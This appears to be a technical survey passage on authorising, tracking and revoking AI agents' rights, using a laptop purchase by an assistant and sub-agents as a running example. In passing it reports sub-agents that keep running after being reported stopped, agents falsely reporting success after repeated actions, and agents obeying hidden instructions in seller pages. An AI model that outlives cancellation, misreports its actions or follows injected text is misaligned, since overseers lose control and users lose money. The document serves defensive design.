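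A security team that suspects the buying assistant has followed a hidden instruction would probably prefer the cascade, because the buying assistant may have passed bad instructions to the price checker. The budget assistant's grant doesn't rule that out. Stopping everything below the buying assistant and later restoring the unaffected parts takes some work but limits the damage. If the team suspects the price checker itself, it should withdraw all the price checker's rights, whoever granted them.

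VERA's rule gives the wrong result when a right requires the consent of everyone who grants it. If two Treasurers must both agree to a payment, either one's withdrawal should end the right to make it, even though the other's grant still stands. Liu, Yu and Jiang exclude such policies, which need a different formula.

When one giver withdraws a grant, a shared agent may also have unfinished work from that giver. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) record which grant each piece of work relies on. A task that began under the buying assistant's grant can continue under the budget assistant's grant only if the second grant is sufficient by itself and the system makes and records a new decision to rely on it. Otherwise the shared agent would in effect still be using the withdrawn grant.

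### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Stopping the assistant does not necessarily stop its sub-agents, which may run as separate programs with their own tokens. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents and found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a program rather than the program itself. An agent can then report that it has stopped a task while the program keeps running.

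The controls for stopping agents also vary. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets an operator cancel individual tasks but has no command to cancel all of them, and does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, has time limits but no command to stop or cancel.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) cancelled runs in six agent toolkits while a tool was working. The tests used fixed programs without a language model, so the results concern only the toolkits. In all five Python toolkits, a tool running on a separate thread finished its action after the toolkit had reported the cancellation. Tools written to be interruptible stopped properly in the three Python toolkits where Khan tested them. The JavaScript version of LangGraph could not interrupt even tools of this kind.

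It is safer to make the sub-agent's authority depend on its parent's. If sub-agents hold short-lived tokens that the parent must renew, the tokens lapse soon after the parent stops. But a crash would then also end useful work. Alternatively, the service can check every grant in the chain above the sub-agent, as DelegateGuard does when it refuses a worker whose task the user has cancelled. A sub-agent that belongs to another company is harder to stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations lose unilateral control once they deploy agents in a shared environment, so the agreement between them should settle who must stop which agents.

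### Queued work that wakes after cancellation

Suppose the checkout sub-agent has queued a laptop order for the shop to process at 15:00. At 14:00 the runtime cancels the task, the issuer withdraws the token and the sub-agent's program ends. All three operations succeed, but the shop still processes the order at 15:00 because it accepted the order while the token was valid and does not check the token again.

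Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can cause nothing further. For the laptop it would work as follows:

1. A central record marks the user's grant as withdrawn. Nobody can create new authority from it.
2. Every service that could still act on the grant sets up a fence, a rule that refuses any action relying on it from then on.
3. Each service reports which actions it accepted before its fence was in place, and which messages it sent to or received from other services.
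4. A checker matches the messages sent with those received, so that an order on its way between two services does not escape notice.
5. The checker reports that the grant is finished, that it is still active somewhere, or that the evidence is insufficient.

In simulated tests, the service refused a late action only when a fence had been set up. The action went through in both runs that used cancellation alone, and in the one run that marked the grant as withdrawn but set up no fence. With a fence, the service refused the action in both runs, as well as after a restart and when another program was working from an old copy of the records. These tests involved no outside services. A real shop would have to support fences, and if it provided no information about its queue, the checker could only report insufficient evidence.

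Khan instead places a single gate, SoundGate, between the agents and everything they can affect. After a cancellation, the gate refuses further actions from that run. As long as all actions passed through it, the gate stopped every violation found in the six toolkits and added about a millisecond per action. To stop the queued laptop order, the gate would have to be between the queue and the shop, because a gate in front of the queue would already have let the order through.

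### An order with an unknown outcome

The hardest case is an order already in transit when the user revokes the grant. For example, the checkout sub-agent sends an order for $1,420 at 13:59, the connection fails before a reply arrives, and the user revokes the grant at 14:00.

| What happened to the order | What revocation changes | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | nobody may send it again | nothing |
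| The card company charged the card | nothing | decide whether to return the laptop |
| It is still on its way | the card company can refuse it, if it checks for revocation when the order arrives | find out whether it did |

Zhou and Zhang use a similar purchase to show that revocation blocks a retry but leaves it unclear whether the first request succeeded. The workflow should therefore keep a record of the order, its unknown outcome and the grant under which the agent sent it. As with a lost payment from a shared budget, the order should count against the user's limit until someone confirms the outcome.

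Before the revocation, the sub-agent could have checked whether the order went through by repeating it with the same idempotency key. After the revocation this is unsafe, because if the first order never arrived, the repeat would buy the laptop. The sub-agent or the runtime needs a separate query that only reads the order's status. An answer of "no charge" is not final while the order may still be on its way, but it becomes final if the card company also agrees to refuse that key from then on.

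Services differ in whether they can cancel an order, recognise a duplicate or report an outcome, and Zhou and Zhang suggest basing the recovery rules for each service on what it can do. If a shop can do none of these, the user has to wait for a bank statement or a parcel to find out what happened to the order.

An agent's own account is poor evidence. In Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action by mistake. Agents can also choose the wrong key when they retry. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered models a valid key and an unneeded one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the unneeded key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. This is another reason to let the runtime handle the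 key, and the runtime should make the status query too.

Revoking everything at once can cause a smaller problem. If the card company did charge the card, the accounts department still needs the receipt, but the assistant no longer has the right to send it. The user should be able to withdraw the right to buy but leave the right to send the receipt in place until someone has settled the order.

A refund can return the money, but it is a new action that needs the shop's cooperation and its own authorisation. Information is harder to take back. Revocation can stop the assistant from reading a file again, but the assistant can still use the notes it has already made from that file unless other rules restrict their use. If the assistant has typed the company's confidential budget into the shop's delivery notes, withdrawing every token will not remove the budget from the shop's records. The company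 can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it cannot do this for a leaked budget.

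## Recording who holds authority at a given moment

To withdraw the right to charge the company card, the user has to know who has it. Suppose the company's security officer asks about the card while the purchase is under way. The officer might want to know:

- who can charge the card now
- who could gain that right later
- who could get the card charged without ever having the right

A list of current permissions shows only who holds authority now. Predicting who could gain it also requires the rules by which permissions change. Working out who could influence a holder requires a model of who can send the holder text and how the holder reacts.

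### Predicting where a right can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a program could make such predictions. They added rules for changing the access matrix. Langweg's *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model* lists the six basic operations: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. A designer combines these into commands, such as "if the assistant has 'charge' with a copy flag, enter 'charge' in the sub-agent's row". A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it in a cell that did not have it.

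Harrison and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every matrix and every set of commands, whether a right can leak. The proof, which Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, outlines, builds a Turing machine out of an access matrix. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The construction works roughly like this:

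1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and a right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol on that square.
2. Each subject has a right called "own" over the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
3. An extra right marks the square that the machine is reading and the state the machine is in.
4. For each of the machine's instructions, a command checks for the matching rights and replaces them.
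5. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
6. One special right represents the halted state, so it appears only if the machine halts.

A procedure that could always detect a leak could also tell whether any Turing machine will halt. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

The result concerns all possible sets of commands, and some particular sets are easier. If nobody can create subjects or objects, the matrix has a fixed size, and a program could in principle try every state the matrix can reach. The question remains undecidable if commands cannot delete rights, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes. It is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the original proof of how hard that case is. Agent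 runtimes do not fit that case, because starting a sub-agent that can read a catalogue takes two operations, creating a subject and entering a right.

### The take-grant model

*Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, contrasts this result with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. In their system, which became known as the take-grant model, the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. The model represents parties and resources as points in a graph and rights as labelled arrows, and it allows only four kinds of change.

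| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | X has "take" over Y, and Y has a right over Z | X gains that right over Z |
| Grant | X has "grant" over Y, and X has a right over Z | Y gains that right over Z |
| Create | none | X makes a new point and has any rights it likes over it |
| Remove | X has a right over Y | X gives up that right |

Suppose the assistant can take rights from its sub-agent, so that it can recover them when the sub-agent finishes.

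```
catalogue <--read-- sub-agent <--take-- assistant --charge--> card
```

Rights seem able to move only from the sub-agent to the assistant. But the sub-agent can still get the right to charge the card:

1. The sub-agent creates a folder and has "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The assistant takes the sub-agent's "grant" right over the folder.
3. The assistant grants the folder the right to charge the card.
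4. The sub-agent takes that right from the folder.

When both parties are active, either can therefore end up with the other's rights if any path of "take" and "grant" arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A program only has to search for such a path, so it finds the answer quickly. The catalogue can't get the right to charge the card, because only a "read" arrow connects it to the others.

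The assistant has to cooperate in steps 2 and 3. An ordinary program would cooperate only if a programmer had written it to, but an agent might cooperate because of a hidden instruction. Assuming that every agent will cooperate is safer, even though this overestimates how far rights will spread.

If a runtime lets developers write arbitrary rules for handing over rights, no checking program can work for every set of rules. The take-grant model, by contrast, stays easy to check even with unlimited creation, because a new point starts with a connection only to its creator. A runtime can therefore let agents start as many sub-agents as they like, provided it fixes a few simple rules for passing rights on. For the card, the operator could give the right to a payment component and allow no "take" or "grant" arrows between it and any agent. No sub-agent could then gain the right, however many there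 were.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a stricter design in which only people can create agents, though agents can still pass limited permissions along a chain. The restriction makes the system easier to check, but it also means the assistant could not start a price checker by itself.

The take-grant model does not represent amounts or deadlines. It can show that a sub-agent might get the right to charge the card, but not that the right covers only one laptop.

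### Who can influence a holder

Even if only the payment component holds authority, the sub-agent can still recommend a laptop based on a page written by a seller. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation for agents, argues that no general method can predict the effect of such text. An agent with external memory and repeated tool calls can perform any computation, so predicting whether it will take a particular action is as hard as predicting whether a Turing machine will halt.

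A runtime can stop every agent after an hour, and tests can estimate how often an agent obeys hidden instructions, though they can't predict every case. The survey's conclusion that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance is therefore too strong.

A system can also limit an agent's effects without predicting them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves such a limit for a monitor that accepts only signed grants, which a web page cannot forge, and allows a call only if the grant covers all its possible effects. Whatever the agent reads, it can then cause only effects that the grant allows. A hostile page can still influence which of those effects occur, or stop the purchase altogether. The proof also assumes that the monitor has an accurate description of what each tool can do, which is hard to guarantee for somebody else's service.

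The security officer can therefore list everyone who can write text that a holder will read, and use the grant's limits to work out the most damage they could do. The list will usually be long, because it includes every shop whose pages the assistant reads.

### Three ways to record current holders

| Record | Who can charge the card now | Why they can | What happens after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
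| None, only a bearer token | anyone with a copy, but the issuer knows only whom it gave the token to | whatever the token states | copies work until they expire, unless the card company checks with the issuer |
| Central table of holders | everyone in the table | no information | an administrator has to work out who else should lose the right |
| Relationship graph | everyone with a valid chain of grants | the chain | the service follows the remaining chains |

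Many services do not even identify their callers. Wei and Xiong cite a measurement of 7,973 live tool servers on the internet, 40.55% of which offered tools without authentication.

A central table of who holds each right is enough until somebody withdraws a grant. Suppose a company lets a buying assistant read a supplier's catalogue, and the assistant passes this right to a price checker. A second company has the same arrangement but also grants the right to the price checker directly. Both companies' tables list the same two holders. If each company withdraws its grant to the buying assistant, the price checker should lose the right in the first company and keep it in the second. The tables don't record where the price checker got the right, so the path-based revocation described earlier needs a graph.

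In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculated how much information such a record needs. Without revocation, one bit per agent for each right is enough. With unrestricted revocation, the number of bits grows with the square of the number of agents. For one right and 100 agents, that is about 10,000 bits instead of 100, which is still little more than a kilobyte, so storage is not the problem.

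Keeping the record correct is the harder task, and language models do it badly. Choi and colleagues gave models pairs of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a withdrawal. When two open models updated their own notes as events arrived, Qwen answered both questions correctly in 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma in 61. With an exact record, which would have fitted in the space allowed for the notes, they did so in 94 and 88. In another test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions both with and without a gate outside the model. The gate blocked all eight, which went through when it was absent.

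### Adding agents to an existing permission graph

Most companies already record what their employees may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to that record without rewriting the existing rules. Like Google's permissions service, Zanzibar, they store permissions as relationships, such as "the user is a viewer of this folder". Their software runs on OpenFGA, an open-source program modelled on Zanzibar.

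They distinguish six types of delegation.

| Type | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|
| Full | the assistant may do anything the user may do |
| Scoped | it may use only the catalogue and the card |
| Conditional | it may act only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | it may delegate only one step further |
| Temporal | it may act only until 18:00 |
| Group | it may act only if two managers approve |

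Time limits and other conditions can be attached directly to a relationship in the graph, but a depth limit needs a separate set of rules for each level. For group approvals, a trusted component has to count the approvals before it adds the delegation.

The overlay adds agents, sessions and scopes to the graph. A session is one running instance of an agent, and a scope is an area of work, such as the purchasing department. For a permission r on a resource o, the rule is

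allowed(r, o) = D(r, o) ∪ (S(o) ∩ C(r, o))

- D(r, o) is everyone the company's existing rules allow.
- S(o) is the set of agents with an active session in the resource's scope.
- C(r, o) is the set of agents with a valid delegation chain from a person in D(r, o).

Suppose the user is allowed to read a supplier's price list and has delegated authority to the assistant, which has delegated it to the sub-agent. The sub-agent can read the list while it has a session in the purchasing scope. If the user moves to another department and loses access, the sub-agent loses it too, unless it has a delegation chain from someone else with access.

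Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay leaves the permissions of people and existing services unchanged. They also prove that whenever the overlay allows an agent to do something, there is a person who is permitted to do it, a valid delegation chain from that person to the agent, and a suitable session. The proofs require, among other things, that the company's existing rules never treat an agent as a person.

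However, the formal rules do not require the session and the delegation to belong to the same job. An agent that works for two people could use a session opened for one person's task together with a delegation from the other. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) avoids this by attaching one delegation path to each request and rejecting any combination of unrelated paths. The overlay also keeps no running totals, so it cannot enforce a limit of one laptop.

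The researchers measured the overhead on models of Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 relationships. Each run had 1,000 operations. In the overlay runs, a fifth of the operations added new delegations.

| Measure | Result with the overlay |
|---|---|
| Median time for a check | up to 32% longer, always under 7 milliseconds |
| Mean time for a check | up to 2.2 times as long |
| Median time to add a delegation | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
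| Memory | from 5% less to 20% more |

The mean check time rose much more than the median, so a minority of checks became much slower. The delegation chains were also short, with at most two handovers after the first agent. Even so, a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a purchase.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) would instead use a Zanzibar-like service only for each principal's basic permissions. A separate component would work out what a delegation chain allows at the moment of a request. Tallam's reason is that existing policy engines usually reduce a chain to its most recent caller. A separate component can more easily account for earlier events in a session, but the company must then keep two systems consistent.

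### When copies of the record disagree

A large company keeps copies of its permission record in several places. If a user withdraws a right in London and the change takes two seconds to reach Singapore, the two copies differ during that time.

The order of changes can matter even more. Suppose the user removes the price checker's access to a shared folder at 14:00 and adds the confidential budget to it at 14:01. A server that has the new file but the old permissions would let the price checker read the budget.

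Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens. When the user saves the budget, the folder's software gets a token that represents the time and stores it with the file. When the price checker later tries to open the file, the software sends the token with its permission check. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the token, so it cannot miss the removal at 14:00, but it may miss a change made after 14:01.

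The token therefore limits how old the record can be but doesn't ensure that it is current. That is good enough for the budget, but for a purchase the card company should consult the main copy. If it had only a token from 13:00, when the assistant received its grant, a check could miss a withdrawal at 14:00.

Even the main copy can only put events in the sequence in which it processes them. Bucci points out that an order and a withdrawal can be concurrent, in the sense defined by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. If they happen on different machines and neither could have affected the other, there may be no fact about which came first. Some component has to process them one at a time and treat that sequence as final. There is then a definite answer to who holds the right at 14:00, but only according to that component's record.

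### The minimum record

The failures described so far suggest that a record needs eight fields for each holder. The entry below is for A, one of two buying sub-agents.

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | sub-agent A | the card company cannot tell whose order to accept |
| Giver | assistant | withdrawing the assistant's right may not affect A |
| Root grant | the user's laptop purchase | two sub-agents can each buy a laptop |
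| Limits | one laptop, $1,450, until 15:00 | A can buy anything at any time |
| Spent or reserved | one laptop and $1,420 reserved | A can use the same right twice |
| Runtime instance | the cloud server's third start | an old copy of A can still place orders |
| Grant version | 1 | A can rely on terms that the user has since changed |
| Status | active | a withdrawn right looks like a valid one |

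DelegateGuard's grants cover several of these fields but have no amount or version.

Designers often leave it to another party to track how much an agent has spent. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, a token states the maximum budget but not the running balance. The runtime has to add up what the agent has spent, because the party that checks the token does not.

Single-use tokens do not solve this either. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe an agent that retries a task and receives a fresh token for an approval it has already used, which lets it act twice even though each token works only once. They show that the issuer can prevent this only by keeping a lasting record of the approved action, the approval and the remaining budget. Their own tokens and an ordinary server record worked equally well when both kept that information.

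The record also has to connect each action to the grant that authorized it. Bucci mentions a system that signed the permissions and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to valid permissions. The designers fixed this with a single signature over both.

Wei and Xiong prove that a shared record can enforce a budget. If B is the budget, s the amount spent, q the amount reserved and x a new request, the record accepts the request only if

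s + q + x ≤ B

It must check this and reserve x in one indivisible step. Since every payment first needs a reservation, the total spent can never exceed B, however many agents share the budget. The proof assumes that the record is available and accurate, and does not cover a service that charges after accepting its withdrawal.

It also covers only one task. Someone who divides a purchase into n tasks can spend up to n × B. To prevent this, Wei and Xiong suggest a further limit on everything a person's agents do over a period. Their paper specifies this design but does not test it in use.

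### The laptop purchase in five steps

Suppose the assistant shares its right with sub-agents A and B, so that whichever finds a good laptop first can buy it.

| Time | Event | Who can start a new order | Spent | Reserved | Version and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The user authorises the assistant | assistant | nothing | nothing | 1, active |
| 13:20 | The assistant shares the right with A and B | assistant, A and B | nothing | nothing | 1, active |
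| 13:40 | A reserves the laptop and sends its order, but gets no reply | nobody | nothing | one laptop, $1,420 | 1, active, outcome unknown |
| 14:00 | The user withdraws the right to buy | nobody | nothing | one laptop, $1,420 | 2, withdrawn, outcome unknown |
| 14:10 | The card company confirms the charge | nobody | one laptop, $1,420 | nothing | 2, withdrawn |

At 13:40, B finds a laptop too. If checking and reserving were separate steps, A and B could both see one laptop left and then both reserve it. Atomic reservation combines the steps into a single database instruction, "reserve one laptop if one is left". The database processes A's request first, so B's fails.

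A can retry with the same idempotency key until 14:00, but after that the runtime can only check the outcome. If the final answer at 14:10 had been no charge, the reservation would have ended, but nobody could have bought a laptop, because the user had withdrawn the grant.

If the operator had moved A to another server at 13:50, the record would have changed A's runtime instance but kept the reservation. The old server could no longer have used the right, and the new one could not have reserved a second laptop.

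*Agent libOS* follows a similar process for rights with a limited number of uses:

1. In one database transaction, the runtime checks the agent's rights, reserves a use and records what the agent is about to do.
2. It checks the rights again just before it contacts the outside service.
3. It records whether the action succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome.
4. It returns the reserved use only if it can establish that the action never started.

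An action uses up the right even if its outcome is unknown, and the runtime does not repeat it after a crash. In the timeline, A could not have repeated its order even before 14:00. This rule is more cautious than allowing a retry with the same key, but it also works with services that do not recognise duplicates.

The runtime also has budgets for resources such as tool calls and data. It counts each use against the budgets of the agent and every agent above it, so that sub-agents cannot exceed a shared limit. These budgets do not cover money, so the card company or a custodian would need to keep a similar count for real purchases. In the developers' own tests, the system allowed none of 119 unauthorised effects and blocked none of 119 legitimate ones. Those tests used prepared actions, so they mainly show that the checks work as designed, not how agents behave.

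### Hard cases for the word "holder"

If two agents share a memory that contains a bearer token, both hold the authority it grants, regardless of what the table shows. If a component outside the model keeps the key and accepts requests only from the assistant's session, the price checker does not hold that authority. However, the price checker can still leave a note in the shared memory to buy a certain laptop, and the assistant may later treat that note as its own decision.

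Sometimes a single model plays two agents in one conversation. No outside component can then distinguish their requests, so the record should treat them as one holder with the permissions of both. In general, a system should list two agents as separate holders only if it can distinguish their requests.

Bucci describes a related problem, the "shadow delegate", in which an agent starts a tool or program that acts under the agent's identity. The program has no more authority than the agent, but the log shows only the agent's activity, and the user never agreed to the program's involvement. The runtime should give such a program its own entry before it can act.

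A forked agent has the same name, memory and past as the original, so neither copy can prove from its own data that it is the original. The runtime has to give each copy a new instance number and keep that number outside the saved state, or the next fork will copy it. Only one copy should keep the right to buy the laptop, and it matters little which, as long as the record names that copy before either can act. The attacks in *ACRFence* showed that a restored copy may have no memory of having already used an approval.

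A sub-agent that only makes recommendations to an assistant does not hold authority, even if the assistant accepts every one. Listing it as a holder would be misleading, because withdrawing a right it does not have would change nothing. If the log stores the sub-agent's recommendations next to the assistant's orders, an auditor who sees that the assistant accepted all 500 recommendations will know that its approval provides little protection.

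### What the record costs

A reservation adds a check and a database update to each purchase. This took a few milliseconds in tests on one computer, and contacting a distant server would add more. The delay is unimportant when buying a laptop but could add up when reading thousands of catalogue pages. A recent copy of the record is enough for reading those pages.

Wei and Xiong require the system to refuse purchases when it cannot reach the central record, so an outage stops all agents from spending money. The separate allowances that Zhu and Wang propose would let some agents continue. The record is also an attractive target, because someone who can edit it can authorise a purchase or hide one. *Agent libOS* treats administrators with direct access to its database as trusted, since they could change the evidence.

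Finally, a record of who may act for whom also reveals what people do. The laptop entry shows what the user wanted to buy, when, for how much and through which agents. Ibrahim and Li suggest that an auditor could ask which agents still have access to Bob's health records. Bob might want to know this too, but the answer could reveal which doctors and insurers he deals with. A cap on the total a person's agents spend is even more intrusive, because the company has to link all of that person's tasks to enforce it.

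Companies can reduce this intrusion by restricting who may search the record and by deleting details they no longer need. *Agent libOS* can gradually replace the stored content of completed actions with a summary and then a hash, while keeping the links between each action and its authorisation. Soon after the laptop purchase, the company could delete the list of shops the assistant visited, but it should keep the entry showing that the approval was used for as long as any service would still accept that approval.
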